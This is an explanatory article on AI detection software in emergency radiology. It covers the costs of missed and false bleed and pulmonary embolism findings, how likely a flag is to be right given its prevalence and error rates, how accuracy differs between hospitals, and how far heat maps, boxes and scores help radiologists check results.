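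Doctors rarely make serious errors when reading head CTs. Khoruzhaya's team checked 3,409 head CTs from 67 Moscow hospitals, where radiologists could see the output of commercial AI software. The radiologists missed 12 of 1,101 bleeds, and the AI missed 45. In an observational study that the guideline cites, stroke neurologists reading CTs remotely disagreed with neuroradiologists in clinically relevant ways on fewer than 2% of scans.

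Doctors have more time to correct a mistake when the patient takes an ordinary blood thinner. If a man on a blood thinner falls and the radiologist misses a thin bleed, the patient may go home and take his next tablet. The hospital can still call him back if the report is corrected the next morning, though most of a bleed's growth happens in the first 6 to 24 hours.

A false alarm does harm too. If the radiologist reports a calcification as blood, a stroke patient may not get the clot-dissolving drug at all. Based on the guideline's estimate of the drug's benefit, roughly eight in every 100 patients refused it this way would lose a better outcome. A false alarm that only delays the drug does less harm. Each 15 minutes of faster treatment is associated with 4% lower odds of dying in hospital. If 10% of patients would otherwise die, that is about four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

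The guideline allows for some wrong diagnoses for the sake of speed. Seizures and migraines can mimic a stroke, but the guideline advises against delaying stroke treatment for extra tests to rule them out unless there is reason to fear a bleed. Only about 0.5% of patients who are treated for a stroke but turn out to have a mimic go on to bleed.

### Missed and false pulmonary emboli

The usual treatment for a PE is an anticoagulant, a blood thinner that stops clots from growing and new ones from forming. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite mortality above 30% without treatment and below 10% with it. If those figures are right, 100 missed PEs cause more than 20 extra deaths.

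The commonly quoted 26% to 30% mortality for untreated pulmonary embolism (PE) probably overstates the danger for most emergency patients. Calder, Herbert and Henderson (2005), in *The Mortality of Untreated Pulmonary Embolism in Emergency Department Patients*, traced that figure to studies going back to the 1940s, mostly of hospital inpatients and autopsies. Among ambulatory patients whose PE went undiagnosed or untreated, mortality was below 5%. The risk for someone who walks in with chest pain and a modest clot is surely closer to that figure than to 30%, though someone in shock from a large clot is in far greater danger. The newest US guideline sorts PE patients into five categories of severity, and those in the mildest, who have no symptoms, can safely go home from the emergency department, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026).

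Good figures for the harm per hour of delay are hard to find, but a rough estimate is possible. Roy, Moumneh and colleagues (2023) write in *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* that about half of untreated pulmonary embolisms recur within three months. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be nearly 0.6% a day, or a little over 0.2% during a ten-hour wait for a senior radiologist to arrive in the morning. The early days are probably riskier than average, which would raise the estimate, but Calder's team found a recurrence rate below 5% in ambulatory patients, which would make it much lower.

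Jelinek, Ingarfield and colleagues (2009) found in *Emergency department diagnosis of pulmonary embolism is associated with significantly reduced mortality* that patients in Perth, Western Australia, whose pulmonary embolism was diagnosed in the emergency department had significantly lower mortality than those diagnosed after admission. Other serious illnesses can hide the symptoms of a clot, which may explain some of the gap.

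A patient wrongly diagnosed with a clot typically takes an unnecessary anticoagulant for three months. Roy and colleagues cite major bleeding in 1.6% of patients over the first three months of treatment, including fatal bleeding in 0.2%. A missed clot is therefore about 100 times as deadly as a false diagnosis on the older mortality figures, or at most 25 times as deadly with Calder's 5% as an upper limit. Bleeding risk also depends on the drug. In a trial of 2,760 patients with clots, 3.3% of those on apixaban and 7.1% of those on rivaroxaban had clinically relevant bleeding, a broader category than major bleeding, within three months (American College of Cardiology's *COBRRA*, 2026).

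False diagnoses may be common, even without AI. At an Irish university hospital, three chest radiologists re-read 174 scans that colleagues had reported as showing a PE, and all three rejected the diagnosis in 45 of them, or 26%, as NEJM Journal Watch reports. The most common source of difficulty was blurring from the patient's breathing, according to *Overdiagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism by Pulmonary CT Angiography* (2015). Another re-reading, described in ACEP Now's *Expanded Testing for Pulmonary Embolism Leads CT Scan Overuse*, found much lower false-positive rates of 3.6% for clots in medium-sized (segmental) branches and 15% for those in the smallest (subsegmental) ones. At the Irish rate, 100 positive reports would include 26 false ones, which would lead to about 0.05 deaths from bleeding, the same expected number as from one missed clot at Calder's 5% death rate.

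It isn't clear that missing the smallest clots does any harm. Isolated subsegmental clots make up about 10% of pulmonary embolism diagnoses, according to *Imaging Pulmonary Embolism in the Era of Subsegmental Clots* (R V, Machur and colleagues, 2026). About 0.8% of low-risk patients treated for them have another clot within 90 days, while major bleeding on anticoagulants reaches about 5% in some groups of patients. No randomised trial has yet shown whether treating these clots does more good than harm. R V, Machur and colleagues warn that AI that finds more of them without becoming more specific could make overdiagnosis worse.

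### Delay in a large-vessel stroke

The HERMES analysis pooled 1,287 patients from five trials of thrombectomy, the removal of a clot by catheter. Doctors had to treat an average of 2.6 patients for one to end up at least one step less disabled on a seven-step scale, according to *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions*. If patients don't get thrombectomy because their clot is missed, about 38 in every 100 of them lose that improvement.

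Late treatment helps less. In HERMES, each hour of delay multiplied the odds of a better outcome by 0.84, and the benefit was no longer statistically significant after 7 hours 18 minutes from the first symptoms. (Later trials found a benefit up to 24 hours in patients selected by more detailed imaging.)

In *Time to Endovascular Treatment and Clinical Outcome in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Dassen, van Es and colleagues (2025) analysed 423 Dutch trial patients with large-vessel strokes who had thrombectomy within six hours. For every 15 minutes of delay, the chance of living independently three months later fell by 2.3 percentage points and the chance of having died rose by 0.7 points. At this rate, the 11 minutes saved in the Houston trial of stroke alerts would keep one or two more patients in every 100 independent.

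The Dutch estimate is steeper than the HERMES one, though their margins of error overlap. Its odds ratio of 0.92 per 15 minutes compounds to about 0.72 per hour. The delays were not random in either analysis, so whatever delayed some patients may also have worsened their outcomes.

Dassen and colleagues found no such loss in 94 patients whose clot was in the M2 segment, a branch further along the same artery. With so few patients, the study could have missed a modest effect. But other trials in medium-sized vessels found that thrombectomy did not improve outcomes over medical treatment, so a delay of minutes probably matters less there.

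A false alarm for a large-vessel clot can wake a team, send a patient to another hospital unnecessarily and occupy staff whom another patient needs. It rarely leads to a catheter in a healthy artery, because specialists normally look at the vessel images first.

### How a false flag harms someone else

When a scan is falsely flagged, the radiologist reads it early and clears it, so that patient may come to no harm, but a patient whose scan has no flag can be harmed.

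In Moscow, the AI falsely flagged 293 of 2,308 scans without a bleed, or about one in eight, while the radiologists falsely reported a bleed on only four of them. Suppose a woman's head CT is next to be read when a phone call takes the radiologist away, and eight more head CTs without a bleed join the queue. At the Moscow rate, the software will on average falsely flag one of the eight and move it ahead of hers. A normal head CT takes about eight and a half minutes to read, so she waits that much longer.

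If she has a large-vessel stroke and nobody starts treating it in the meantime, the wait would lower her chance of living independently by about 1.3 percentage points, according to the Dutch figures. The bleed detector was right not to flag her scan, and her report will be correct when it comes. A hospital that reviewed its false flags by following up the flagged patients would therefore miss her case.

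A stroke team is often already looking at the images of a patient like this. A wrong or late reading is more likely to harm someone whose emergency nobody suspects, such as a patient with one of the 4% of bleeds that the Moscow software missed. Nobody seems to have measured how much each minute of waiting harms such patients.

A correct flag also delays other patients. If all scans take equally long to read, moving one forward does more good than harm only if each minute of waiting harms the flagged patient more than the average patient they overtake. That is almost certainly true of a patient with a fresh, growing bleed, but not of one with nothing urgent. For example, a routine scan after brain surgery may show blood that the surgeons already know about, and the software may delay more urgent patients by correctly flagging it.

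### Whether the stakes are highest in emergency imaging

A missed cancer in breast screening can do as much harm as an error in emergency imaging, although people often say that errors matter more in emergencies than anywhere else. England invites women for a mammogram every three years, and nobody normally looks at cleared images again until the next round. A missed cancer can grow until then, or until the woman finds a lump, and that delay can be fatal. The large-vessel stroke patients in the Dutch analysis were 70 years old on average, so a woman of 50 who dies of a missed cancer may lose more years of life than most of those patients stood to lose.

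The evidence also doesn't support the claim that errors are more frequent in emergencies. Ivanovic's team found no association between reading errors and emergency settings, and most urgent scans in the Dutch on-call study showed nothing that explained the symptoms. Even a deadly kind of error adds few deaths if it is rare. Roy and colleagues report that only about 5% of patients investigated for PE in recent trials had one. If AI prevented radiologists from missing one in ten of those clots, and a missed clot carried a 5% risk of death, it would prevent one death per 4,000 scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found mortality roughly unchanged after the PE platform was introduced, but a benefit that small could easily have gone undetected in their study.

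Many emergency errors can also be corrected when a second radiologist reads the scan. In *Interobserver Agreement between On-Call Radiology Resident and General Radiologist Interpretations*, staff radiologists re-read 694 chest CTs for PE that trainees had read on call. They disagreed with the trainees on 60, or 8.6%, but in most of those cases one of the two readers had called the scan indeterminate. Among the 596 scans that both readers called either positive or negative, they contradicted each other on 21. If the correction comes by morning, a patient with a missed clot has usually gone a night without treatment, and a patient wrongly diagnosed with one has had a dose or two of a blood thinner. By the rough estimate above, most of these patients would not be harmed.

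Some errors in emergency imaging become irreversible much faster than others. A missed bleed can do permanent damage within seconds if the next step is an injection of tenecteplase, and a patient with a missed large-vessel clot loses more brain tissue every minute. A missed pulmonary embolism probably belongs in the same group if the patient is in shock. For most other emergency patients, including many with a bleed or a clot, a doctor can still change the treatment after a second reading.

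## When an unchecked AI flag is worth acting on

A radiologist who has no time to study a flagged scan, and can't see how the software reached its result, can still estimate how likely the flag is to be right. To do this, the radiologist needs to know the software's sensitivity and specificity, and how common the condition is among the patients scanned. Whether the flag is likely enough to be right to justify acting on it depends on the action. Opening a scan early because of a wrong flag wastes a few minutes, but withholding a clot-dissolving drug because of one can leave a stroke patient disabled.

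### The chance that a flag is right

In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm for the detection*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested a Siemens prototype on 2,960 head CTs from a German university hospital. The software flagged 294 of the 314 scans that showed an intracranial hemorrhage (93.6% sensitivity) and cleared 2,545 of the 2,646 that didn't (96.2% specificity).

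Suppose an emergency department uses software with these error rates, and 5% of its head CTs show a bleed. Out of 10,000 scans, 500 show a bleed and the software flags 468 of them. It also flags 3.8% of the 9,500 scans without a bleed, which adds 361 false flags. So 468 of the 829 flags, or 56%, are right.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any prevalence:

chance that a flag is right = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

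| Scans with a bleed | Chance that a flag is right | Chance that an AI-negative result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (the US veterans' teleradiology program) | 41% | 1 in 540 |
| 5% | 56% | 1 in 290 |
| 10.6% (the German hospital) | 74% | 1 in 130 |
| 20% | 86% | 1 in 60 |

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag from this software multiplies the odds of a bleed by about 25, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-flag rate. At 5% prevalence the odds start at 1 to 19, so after a flag they are about 25 to 19. A negative result divides the starting odds by about 15.

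The radiologist can estimate the starting odds for each patient instead of using the hospital's average. A man on blood thinners who is confused after a fall is more likely to have a bleed than a woman with a week of dizziness, so a flag for a bleed is more likely to be right on his scan than on hers. The request form usually includes these details.

### Why an accurate tool can seem inaccurate

In the German study, the software was right on 95.9% of scans, but one in four of its flags was wrong. Radiologists notice the flags, which need their attention, but they have no reason to think about the software when it correctly clears a scan, as it did 2,545 times.

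When a condition is rarer, a smaller share of AI flags are right. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a 2026 review, describes software used to detect pulmonary embolism (PE) on routine CTs of cancer patients, with a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 97.7%. Because 1.3% of the patients had a clot, 36 of the 104 alerts were right. Emergency scans for suspected PE show clots more often, but the usual software is less specific. If one scan in ten showed a clot, about 41% of flags would be right at the pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for PE software.

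Human readers also raise many false alarms when bleeds are uncommon. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026), a first-year trainee read 844 emergency head CTs, of which 7.5% showed a bleed. The trainee correctly cleared 90.8% of the scans without a bleed, but fewer than half of the bleeds the trainee reported were real.

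AI-negative results tend to look more impressive than they should, for the same reason. Tombach and colleagues suggest that the negative predictive value, 99.2% in their study, can serve as an objective indicator of trustworthiness. But software that cleared every scan without analysing it would have had a negative predictive value of 89.4% in the same patients, and 97.3% in the veterans' program. The measure is therefore a poor way to judge the software, although it is the right number to use when deciding about a patient.

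### When the radiologist sees no bleed

Suppose a radiologist with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% checks every flagged scan, with the prevalence still at 5%. The radiologist misses 5% of the 468 correctly flagged bleeds, or about 23, and clears 99% of the 361 false flags, or about 357. So the radiologist finds no bleed in about 380 flagged patients, and 6% of those patients do have one.

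The flag multiplied the odds of a bleed by about 25 and the clean reading divided them by about 20, so the patient's risk is now one in 16, roughly what it was at the start. That is too high to dismiss if the next step is a clot-dissolving drug, but treating all such patients as having a bleed would withhold the drug from 15 patients to protect one. The sensible response is to look at the scan again or have another reader check it.

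This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so a bleed the software misses is no harder than average for the radiologist. But a thin layer of blood against the skull is probably hard for both. The radiologist in the example misses 25 of the 500 bleeds. If the errors are independent, the software also misses one or two of those 25. If it misses half of them, the chance of a bleed when the software flags a scan that the radiologist reads as clear falls from 6% to 3.4%. If it misses all 25, the chance is zero, because the radiologist would then see every bleed that the software flags.

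(Shared false alarms push the other way, but not far. If half of the radiologist's false alarms fell on scans that the software had also falsely flagged, the figure would be 7%.)

Missing the same bleeds does more harm when the software and the radiologist agree on a scan than when they disagree. If their errors are independent, both miss between one and two bleeds per 10,000 scans. If the software misses half of the 25 bleeds that the radiologist misses, that number rises to 12 or 13, with no disagreement to alert anyone.

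*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were statistically independent of what they already knew. They also gave the prediction too little weight, so the two mistakes may partly offset each other when the radiologist and the AI disagree.

It is not yet clear how often radiologists and AI miss the same findings in emergency imaging. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast screening that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI, and proposes that hospitals audit both sets of errors on the same cases. In Moscow, Khoruzhaya and colleagues found no bleed that both had missed. The software had flagged all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists had reported all 45 that the software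 missed. They take this as a sign that people and software fail for different reasons, but it is weak evidence. Independent errors at those rates would produce an average of only about half a shared miss in 1,101 bleeds, so finding none is unsurprising. The experts who set the correct answers could also see both the reports and the AI output, which may have made them less likely to find a bleed missing from both.

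The German study also couldn't have identified many findings that both the report and the software missed, because a second radiologist reviewed only the scans on which the two disagreed.

A cleaner but much smaller test took place at a French trauma centre, where trainees on night shifts wrote their first reports without access to the AI. Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, found that the trainees missed three of 21 bleeds and that the software caught two of those three. The paper reports a combined sensitivity of 95.2% and specificity of 99.3% for trainees and AI. Those figures include the two extra bleeds but leave out the software's six false flags at night, so they hold only if trainees accept every correct flag and reject nearly every wrong one.

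In two studies, the share of disagreements in which the software was right fell in the range of the worked example. In Moscow, the software flagged 305 scans on which the radiologist had reported no bleed, and 12 of them (3.9%) showed one. In the German study, 12 of roughly 113 such scans (11%) did. The Moscow figure is lower, even though bleeds were more common there, because the radiologists missed only 1% of them.

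A radiologist who sees a bleed that the software didn't flag has much better reason to be confident. That happened 49 times in the Moscow sample, and the radiologist was right 45 times.

### Whether a check is worth the minutes

A simple rule can show what makes a check worthwhile. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on patients. Check the AI's result before acting on it when

p × r × L > c × t

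Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, and r is the share of its errors that a check would catch. L is the harm of acting on an error, c is the harm from each minute of delay, and t is the number of minutes the check takes. The left side is the harm the check is expected to prevent, and the right side is the harm caused by the delay.

Decision theorists call the left side the value of information, the expected benefit of finding something out before deciding. It is zero if no answer could change the decision. If a surgeon is going to operate whatever the scan shows, checking the flag first only uses up time.

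Doctors use a related idea, the treatment threshold, which is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating do equally well. For pulmonary embolism (PE) in patients who can walk, the risk of death is at most 5% from a missed clot and about 0.2% from unnecessary treatment. Counting only deaths, that puts the threshold at about 4% or higher. If a PE flag is right 41% of the time, a flagged patient's chance of having a clot is far above the threshold. If a radiologist as good as the one in the example then finds no clot, that chance drops to about 3%, just below the threshold, so the check can change the treatment decision.

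Suppose a stroke patient is waiting for a clot-dissolving drug when the software flags a bleed. Acting on the flag means withholding the drug. At 5% prevalence, p is 0.44. Calcifications can look like blood, so let r be 0.9. Patients wrongly refused the drug lose about an 8% chance of a better outcome, so L is 8 percentage points. The Dutch figures on large-vessel strokes put c at about 0.15 points a minute. A two-minute look therefore saves about 3.2 points (0.44 × 0.9 × 8) and loses 0.3 to the delay. Even with a 20-minute check, the benefit would slightly exceed the loss from delay.

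The rule doesn't account for checks that overturn a correct flag. The radiologist in the example misses 5% of bleeds, so nearly three of every 100 checks would lead to a bleeding patient getting the drug. If that lowers the patient's chance of a good outcome by 50 points, the gain from checking shrinks from 3.2 points to 1.8. If it always eliminates that chance, the gain is about 0.4 points, barely more than the harm from the delay. So a quick glance is a poor reason to overrule a flag before an irreversible treatment. Comparing the bright spot with an older scan, or having a second person look at it, would be better.

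A flag that only moves a scan up the queue needs no check beforehand, because acting on it means opening the scan, which is the check. Other actions are less clear-cut. Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) pooled 45 studies in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*. They argue that in high-risk groups, where more than a third of patients have a bleed and over 85% of flags are right, emergency doctors could start urgent measures while they wait for the radiologist, such as calling a neurosurgeon or giving a drug that reverses a blood thinner. The argument works well for the call, which the doctor can take back. A reversal drug can itself cause clots, so the rule would usually favour checking the scan before giving one.

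### Skimming the scans that AI has cleared

The same calculation can make it look rational to hurry through AI-negative scans. At 5% prevalence, the probability p that such a scan contains a bleed is only 0.35%. Suppose a full reading takes eight and a half minutes and a skim takes two. The bleeds that software misses tend to be small, so suppose also that a full reading catches 80% of those a skim would miss. If missing a bleed lowers the patient's chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, which is a guess, the extra six and a half minutes raise that chance by an average of 0.0035 × 0.8 × 10, or about 0.03 points.

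If the next patient in the queue has a large-vessel stroke that nobody has noticed, that patient loses a full point in those minutes, more than 30 times as much. The radiologist doesn't know who is next. On these numbers, skimming is the better choice whenever the next patient has more than about a one in 36 chance of having such a stroke, which could easily be the case on a bad night.

The 10-point figure may even be too high for most missed bleeds. In the French study, the software missed 11 bleeds, and 10 of them were in the mildest grade of a scale doctors use to judge how much treatment a head injury needs. But the figure is an average, and a thin bleed may matter a great deal for a patient who is about to receive a clot-dissolving drug.

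The argument for skimming has two larger faults. The first is that it takes p from a study done elsewhere. Weissflog and colleagues found sensitivities from 68.2% to 99.7% in published studies of commercial bleed detectors. At 68.2%, with the same specificity and 5% prevalence, an AI-negative result is wrong 1.7% of the time, five times as often as in the example. The break-even chance then rises from one in 36 to about one in seven.

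It also counts only bleeds, and the software's accuracy at detecting them doesn't measure the risk of missing something else. About 35% of urgent CTs in the Dutch on-call study showed something that explained the patient's symptoms, and most of those findings were probably not bleeds. If 2% of AI-negative head CTs show a tumour, fracture or fresh stroke that a skim would miss, the chance of overlooking something important is several times the chance of overlooking a bleed.

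A missing flag may not mean the AI read the scan as negative. According to Del Gaizo and colleagues, the software in the veterans' program returned an error instead of a result on 5.5% of 61,704 head CTs. A radiologist who treats a missing flag as a negative result will assume the AI cleared those scans.

### How accuracy varies between hospitals and patients

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show how far a local p can be from the published one. The last column of this table shows how often each study's flags would be right if 5% of scans showed a bleed, calculated from the study's sensitivity and specificity.

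| Where | Scans with a bleed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were right | Same software at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, head CTs at a university hospital | 10.6% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 74% | 56% |
| Denmark, emergency patients | 7.5% | 87.3% | 74.0% | 21% | 15% |
| France, head injuries | 14.4% | 88.8% | 92.1% | 65% | 37% |
| Turkey, emergency patients | 62.7% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 93% | 29% |
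| Moscow, three products | 21–48% | 93–97% | 75–92% | 69–82% | 17–39% |

The Turkish flags were right most often, but mainly because nearly two-thirds of the patients had a bleed. (The last column assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the mix of patients changes, which is only roughly true.)

In Denmark, four out of five flags were false. In the FDA clearance for that version, the manufacturer reported a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 94.3%, but the software flagged patients without a bleed more than four times as often as those figures suggested. Two-thirds of the false flags came from thickened membranes around the brain or from calcium in the choroid plexus, a normal structure that often calcifies with age. Antulov and colleagues tested an old version, and the manufacturer reports much better figures for the current one. Several of the earlier studies with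 favorable results used collections in which about half the scans showed a bleed.

AI systems normally seem to lose some accuracy when they move from validation to clinical use. Alhasan and colleagues found that the sensitivity of commercial systems fell by about 8% in relative terms.

Sensitivity also varies with the type of bleed. Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, pooled 51 studies and found the lowest sensitivity, 88.4%, for subdural bleeds, which spread in a layer between the brain and the skull. Sensitivity was 95.7% for bleeds inside the brain tissue. For subarachnoid blood, which spreads over the brain's surface, it was 95.1% in this review but 83.6% for the commercial systems that Alhasan's team pooled. This may be because Alexopoulos and colleagues looked for studies of bleeding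 without injury, and a burst aneurysm usually leaves more blood than a knock on the head.

Performance at a single hospital can be worse than either average. Madden Yee's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* covers a 2022 study in Basel in which the software detected only 69.2% of subdural bleeds. The researchers warned of "a false sense of security".

The AI's sensitivity also varies with the reason for the scan. In the Turkish study, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, sensitivity was 94.8% in patients with neurological symptoms and 87.1% in those with injuries. The French software found 93% of bleeds after major trauma but 85.5% after minor trauma, where the bleeds are presumably smaller. A negative AI result therefore does the least to rule out a bleed in patients who have had a minor fall,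 though these patients are also less likely to have a bleed.

Evidence conflicts on whether the software is less accurate at night. In a Turkish study, its sensitivity fell from 94.8% by day to 91.4% at night, and its specificity from 91.2% to 87.1%. Fatigue doesn't affect software, so the likely reasons are sicker patients and blurrier scans. However, the day and night figures don't average out to the study's overall results, so they are approximate at best. In a French study, the software did slightly better at night than overall, but that result is based on only 21 night-time bleeds.

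### A track record in place of reasons

The argument for relying on opaque software is that a treatment decision depends on how likely the disease is, and a hospital can measure how often the software's flags are right by comparing them with its own patients' final diagnoses. If 74% of last year's flags were right, the radiologist has good reason to think the next one has about a 74% chance of being right. This holds whether or not anyone can explain the flag, and an explanation would help only if it changed that estimate.

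The case for acting on an unchecked flag is strongest when the hospital has its own record of the tool's performance, because the Danish figures show that a manufacturer's numbers can be a poor guide to how a tool performs at a particular hospital. Evidence from outside the hospital is also thin. Weissflog and colleagues asked the makers of 19 bleed detectors about their internal validation studies, and none disclosed any.

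Building a local record takes time. The Danish team found 63 bleeds in three months of emergency head CTs, so the AI's true sensitivity could be between 76.5% and 94.4%. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs around 140 bleeds, which would take six to seven months at the Danish rate. Separate figures for subdural bleeds or night shifts would take far longer.

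A software update can make the AI's track record obsolete. Tombach and colleagues ran an older and a newer version of their software on the same 996 scans. The newer version cut missed bleeds from 23 to 12 but raised false flags from 22 to 44, so the share of flags that were right fell from 78% to 67%. A radiologist used to the old version would have trusted the new version's flags too much and its negative results too little. This is one reason for hospitals to keep monitoring the software after they install it.

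Even a perfect record of an AI's past flags only shows how often they were right across a group of patients, and every patient belongs to several groups. An 85-year-old woman who has fallen is one of the hospital's head CT patients, but she also belongs to the smaller groups with minor injuries and with heavily calcified brains. A flag may be right 74% of the time across all head CTs and far less often in patients with heavily calcified brains. The hospital will rarely have enough cases to measure the AI's accuracy in the narrow group that fits her best.

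A confidence score for each scan helps a little. The German software gives one from 50% to 100%. When the researchers treated every result below 60% as suspicious, they caught three or four of the 20 missed bleeds, but this added 73 scans to review. They chose that cut-off using the same scans they tested it on, and they say other hospitals would have to set their own.

The image can give the radiologist a much better idea of whether a particular flag is right. If the flag on the woman's scan points to bright spots in the choroid plexus that appear on both sides and haven't changed since last year, the radiologist can be nearly sure that they are calcium, however often the hospital's flags are right.

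## What explanations let a radiologist check in seconds

The radiologist could quickly dismiss the flag on the 85-year-old woman's scan because it pointed to particular bright spots. Without a location, the radiologist would have had to search the whole scan. Software makers offer several kinds of output to help users judge a result, and people tend to call all of them explanations. Most show where the software found something or what score it gave, and few give a reason that a doctor would recognise.

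### Heat maps, boxes, scores and similar cases

Grad-CAM is a common method for making heat maps. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, divides the image into a coarse grid and records how strongly each of many learned patterns appears in each cell. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by how much it raises the score for a finding such as "bleed", then adds up the weighted values in each cell. It colours the totals and stretches the grid over the image. If the grid is seven cells wide and the image shows 25 cm of head, each cell is about 3.5 cm wide, so the highlighted area can be much larger than a thin bleed.

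Some networks compute a total for each cell of the image and average the totals to get the score. The saliency map displays the same totals cell by cell, which gives the radiologist a location. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map is not independent evidence about the decision.

Other methods explain a network's output without examining its inner workings. LIME, for example, fits a simple model that imitates the network's behaviour on altered versions of one image, then shows which regions mattered in the simple model. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, warns that the simple model may not reflect how the network works. Different methods can also give different explanations. For one of the networks Chapagai and colleagues tested,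 LIME and Grad-CAM agreed only weakly on how closely the network had focused on the chest.

A box usually comes from software trained on images in which experts marked the findings. The software outputs the corners of a rectangle and a score for what is inside.

A confidence score is the network's raw output rescaled to a percentage. A score of 80% works as a probability only if about 80% of the scans with that score show a bleed, and this can stop being true at another hospital. Chapagai and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it on X-rays from Stanford. It still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well above those without. But the scores had shifted so much that, at the threshold set at the NIH, the network detected only 0.8% of patients with fluid, down from 42.4%.

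Software can also show the radiologist similar past cases. The network represents each image as a long list of numbers, and the software displays the stored images whose lists are closest to that of the new image. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* describes a breast ultrasound tool that shows matched examples, a score for how much each example contributed to the result, and a probability of cancer.

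| On the screen | What a radiologist can check in seconds | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Whether the hot region looks abnormal | What in that region raised the score |
| Box | Whether the finding is in the box | Why the software chose that spot, and what it missed outside |
| Confidence score | How far the result is from the threshold | Where the finding is, and whether the percentages hold at this hospital |
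| Similar cases | Whether the images look alike to a radiologist | Whether the likeness matters medically |
| AI-negative result | Nothing | Whether any part of the scan came close to a flag |

### Finding the spot and giving a reason

A box around a suspected bleed shows the radiologist where to look, so they can check a few images instead of searching hundreds. The radiologist still has to judge from the images whether the bright spot is blood, as with the 85-year-old's bright spots. They can do that without knowing how the software reached its result, so a box that lands on a bleed is useful even if the software drew it for a bad reason.

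Showing the location of a finding helps more with some diagnoses than with others. A radiologist shown a clot in a large lung artery will usually recognise it. Location alone is not enough to check a cancer stage, which depends on how many lesions there are and where they have spread. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found that marking individual lesions helped radiologists verify each lesion but not the reasoning behind the stage. Radiologists most trusted the format closest to clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort to use. Most emergency flags are more like the lung clot than the cancer stage. An exception is a small bright spot that could be either calcium or fresh blood, which the radiologist can easily find but may not be able to identify.

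Heat maps are also fairly inaccurate as pointers. On X-rays for which radiologists had outlined the findings, Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the hottest point fell inside the outline. It did for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with a newer type of network, a vision transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, hit the outline 88.8% of the time. The convolutional network did better on findings it had actually flagged, at 68.7%, but even then a radiologist who looked only at the hottest point would have looked in the wrong place for nearly a third of them. That could lead to under-reliance, because someone who finds nothing at the hot spot may reject a correct flag. (These were research networks reading chest X-rays, and a commercial CT product may do better or worse.)

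AI annotations seem to help non-radiologists most. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that emergency and internal medicine doctors read chest X-rays significantly better with annotations, while radiologists improved only slightly. This matters where alerts go straight to the treating team.

### Nothing to look at after a negative result

When AI flags a bleed, a radiologist can check it by looking in one place, but a negative result covers the entire scan, so checking it means reading the whole scan as usual.

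Software could also produce a heat map for a negative result. Chapagai and colleagues found that when their convolutional network missed a finding, its map tended to be more concentrated than when it correctly found nothing. They interpret these misses as cases where the evidence was strong but fell just short of the threshold. But the network's score already contained most of this information, so it would be simpler to tell the radiologist that the score was just below the threshold. Even that would catch few errors, judging by the German bleed detector's confidence scores.

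A negative AI result can influence the reading even when nothing supports it. In an eye-tracking study covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists looked less closely when the AI had missed a cancer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that when AI changed trainees' confidence in reading a mammogram but not their classification, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The study calls this passive reassurance, as opposed to looking again at a finding the AI had highlighted.

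### Three departments at one hospital

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital responded to AI results that came without reasons. They observed work there for over 500 hours. The radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI result, and in every department the two usually differed.

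In the chest department, the software circled possible lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, on CT scans. The radiologists zoomed in on each circle, scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether the spot continued as a blood vessel, changed the contrast and opened older scans. One radiologist, puzzled by three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. These radiologists regularly changed their minds because of the AI, and felt more certain afterwards even when they overruled it. When the software marked nothing, they had nothing to question and were relieved.

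In what the researchers call "AI interrogation", the radiologists were really examining the CT. They found out whether there was a nodule inside the circle the software had drawn, which was what they needed to know, but not why the software had drawn it.

Software also marked the images for breast radiologists, but they saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They typically glanced at the marked areas and dismissed them. One radiologist could not tell why the software had marked some specks of calcium and not others: "They all look identical to me."

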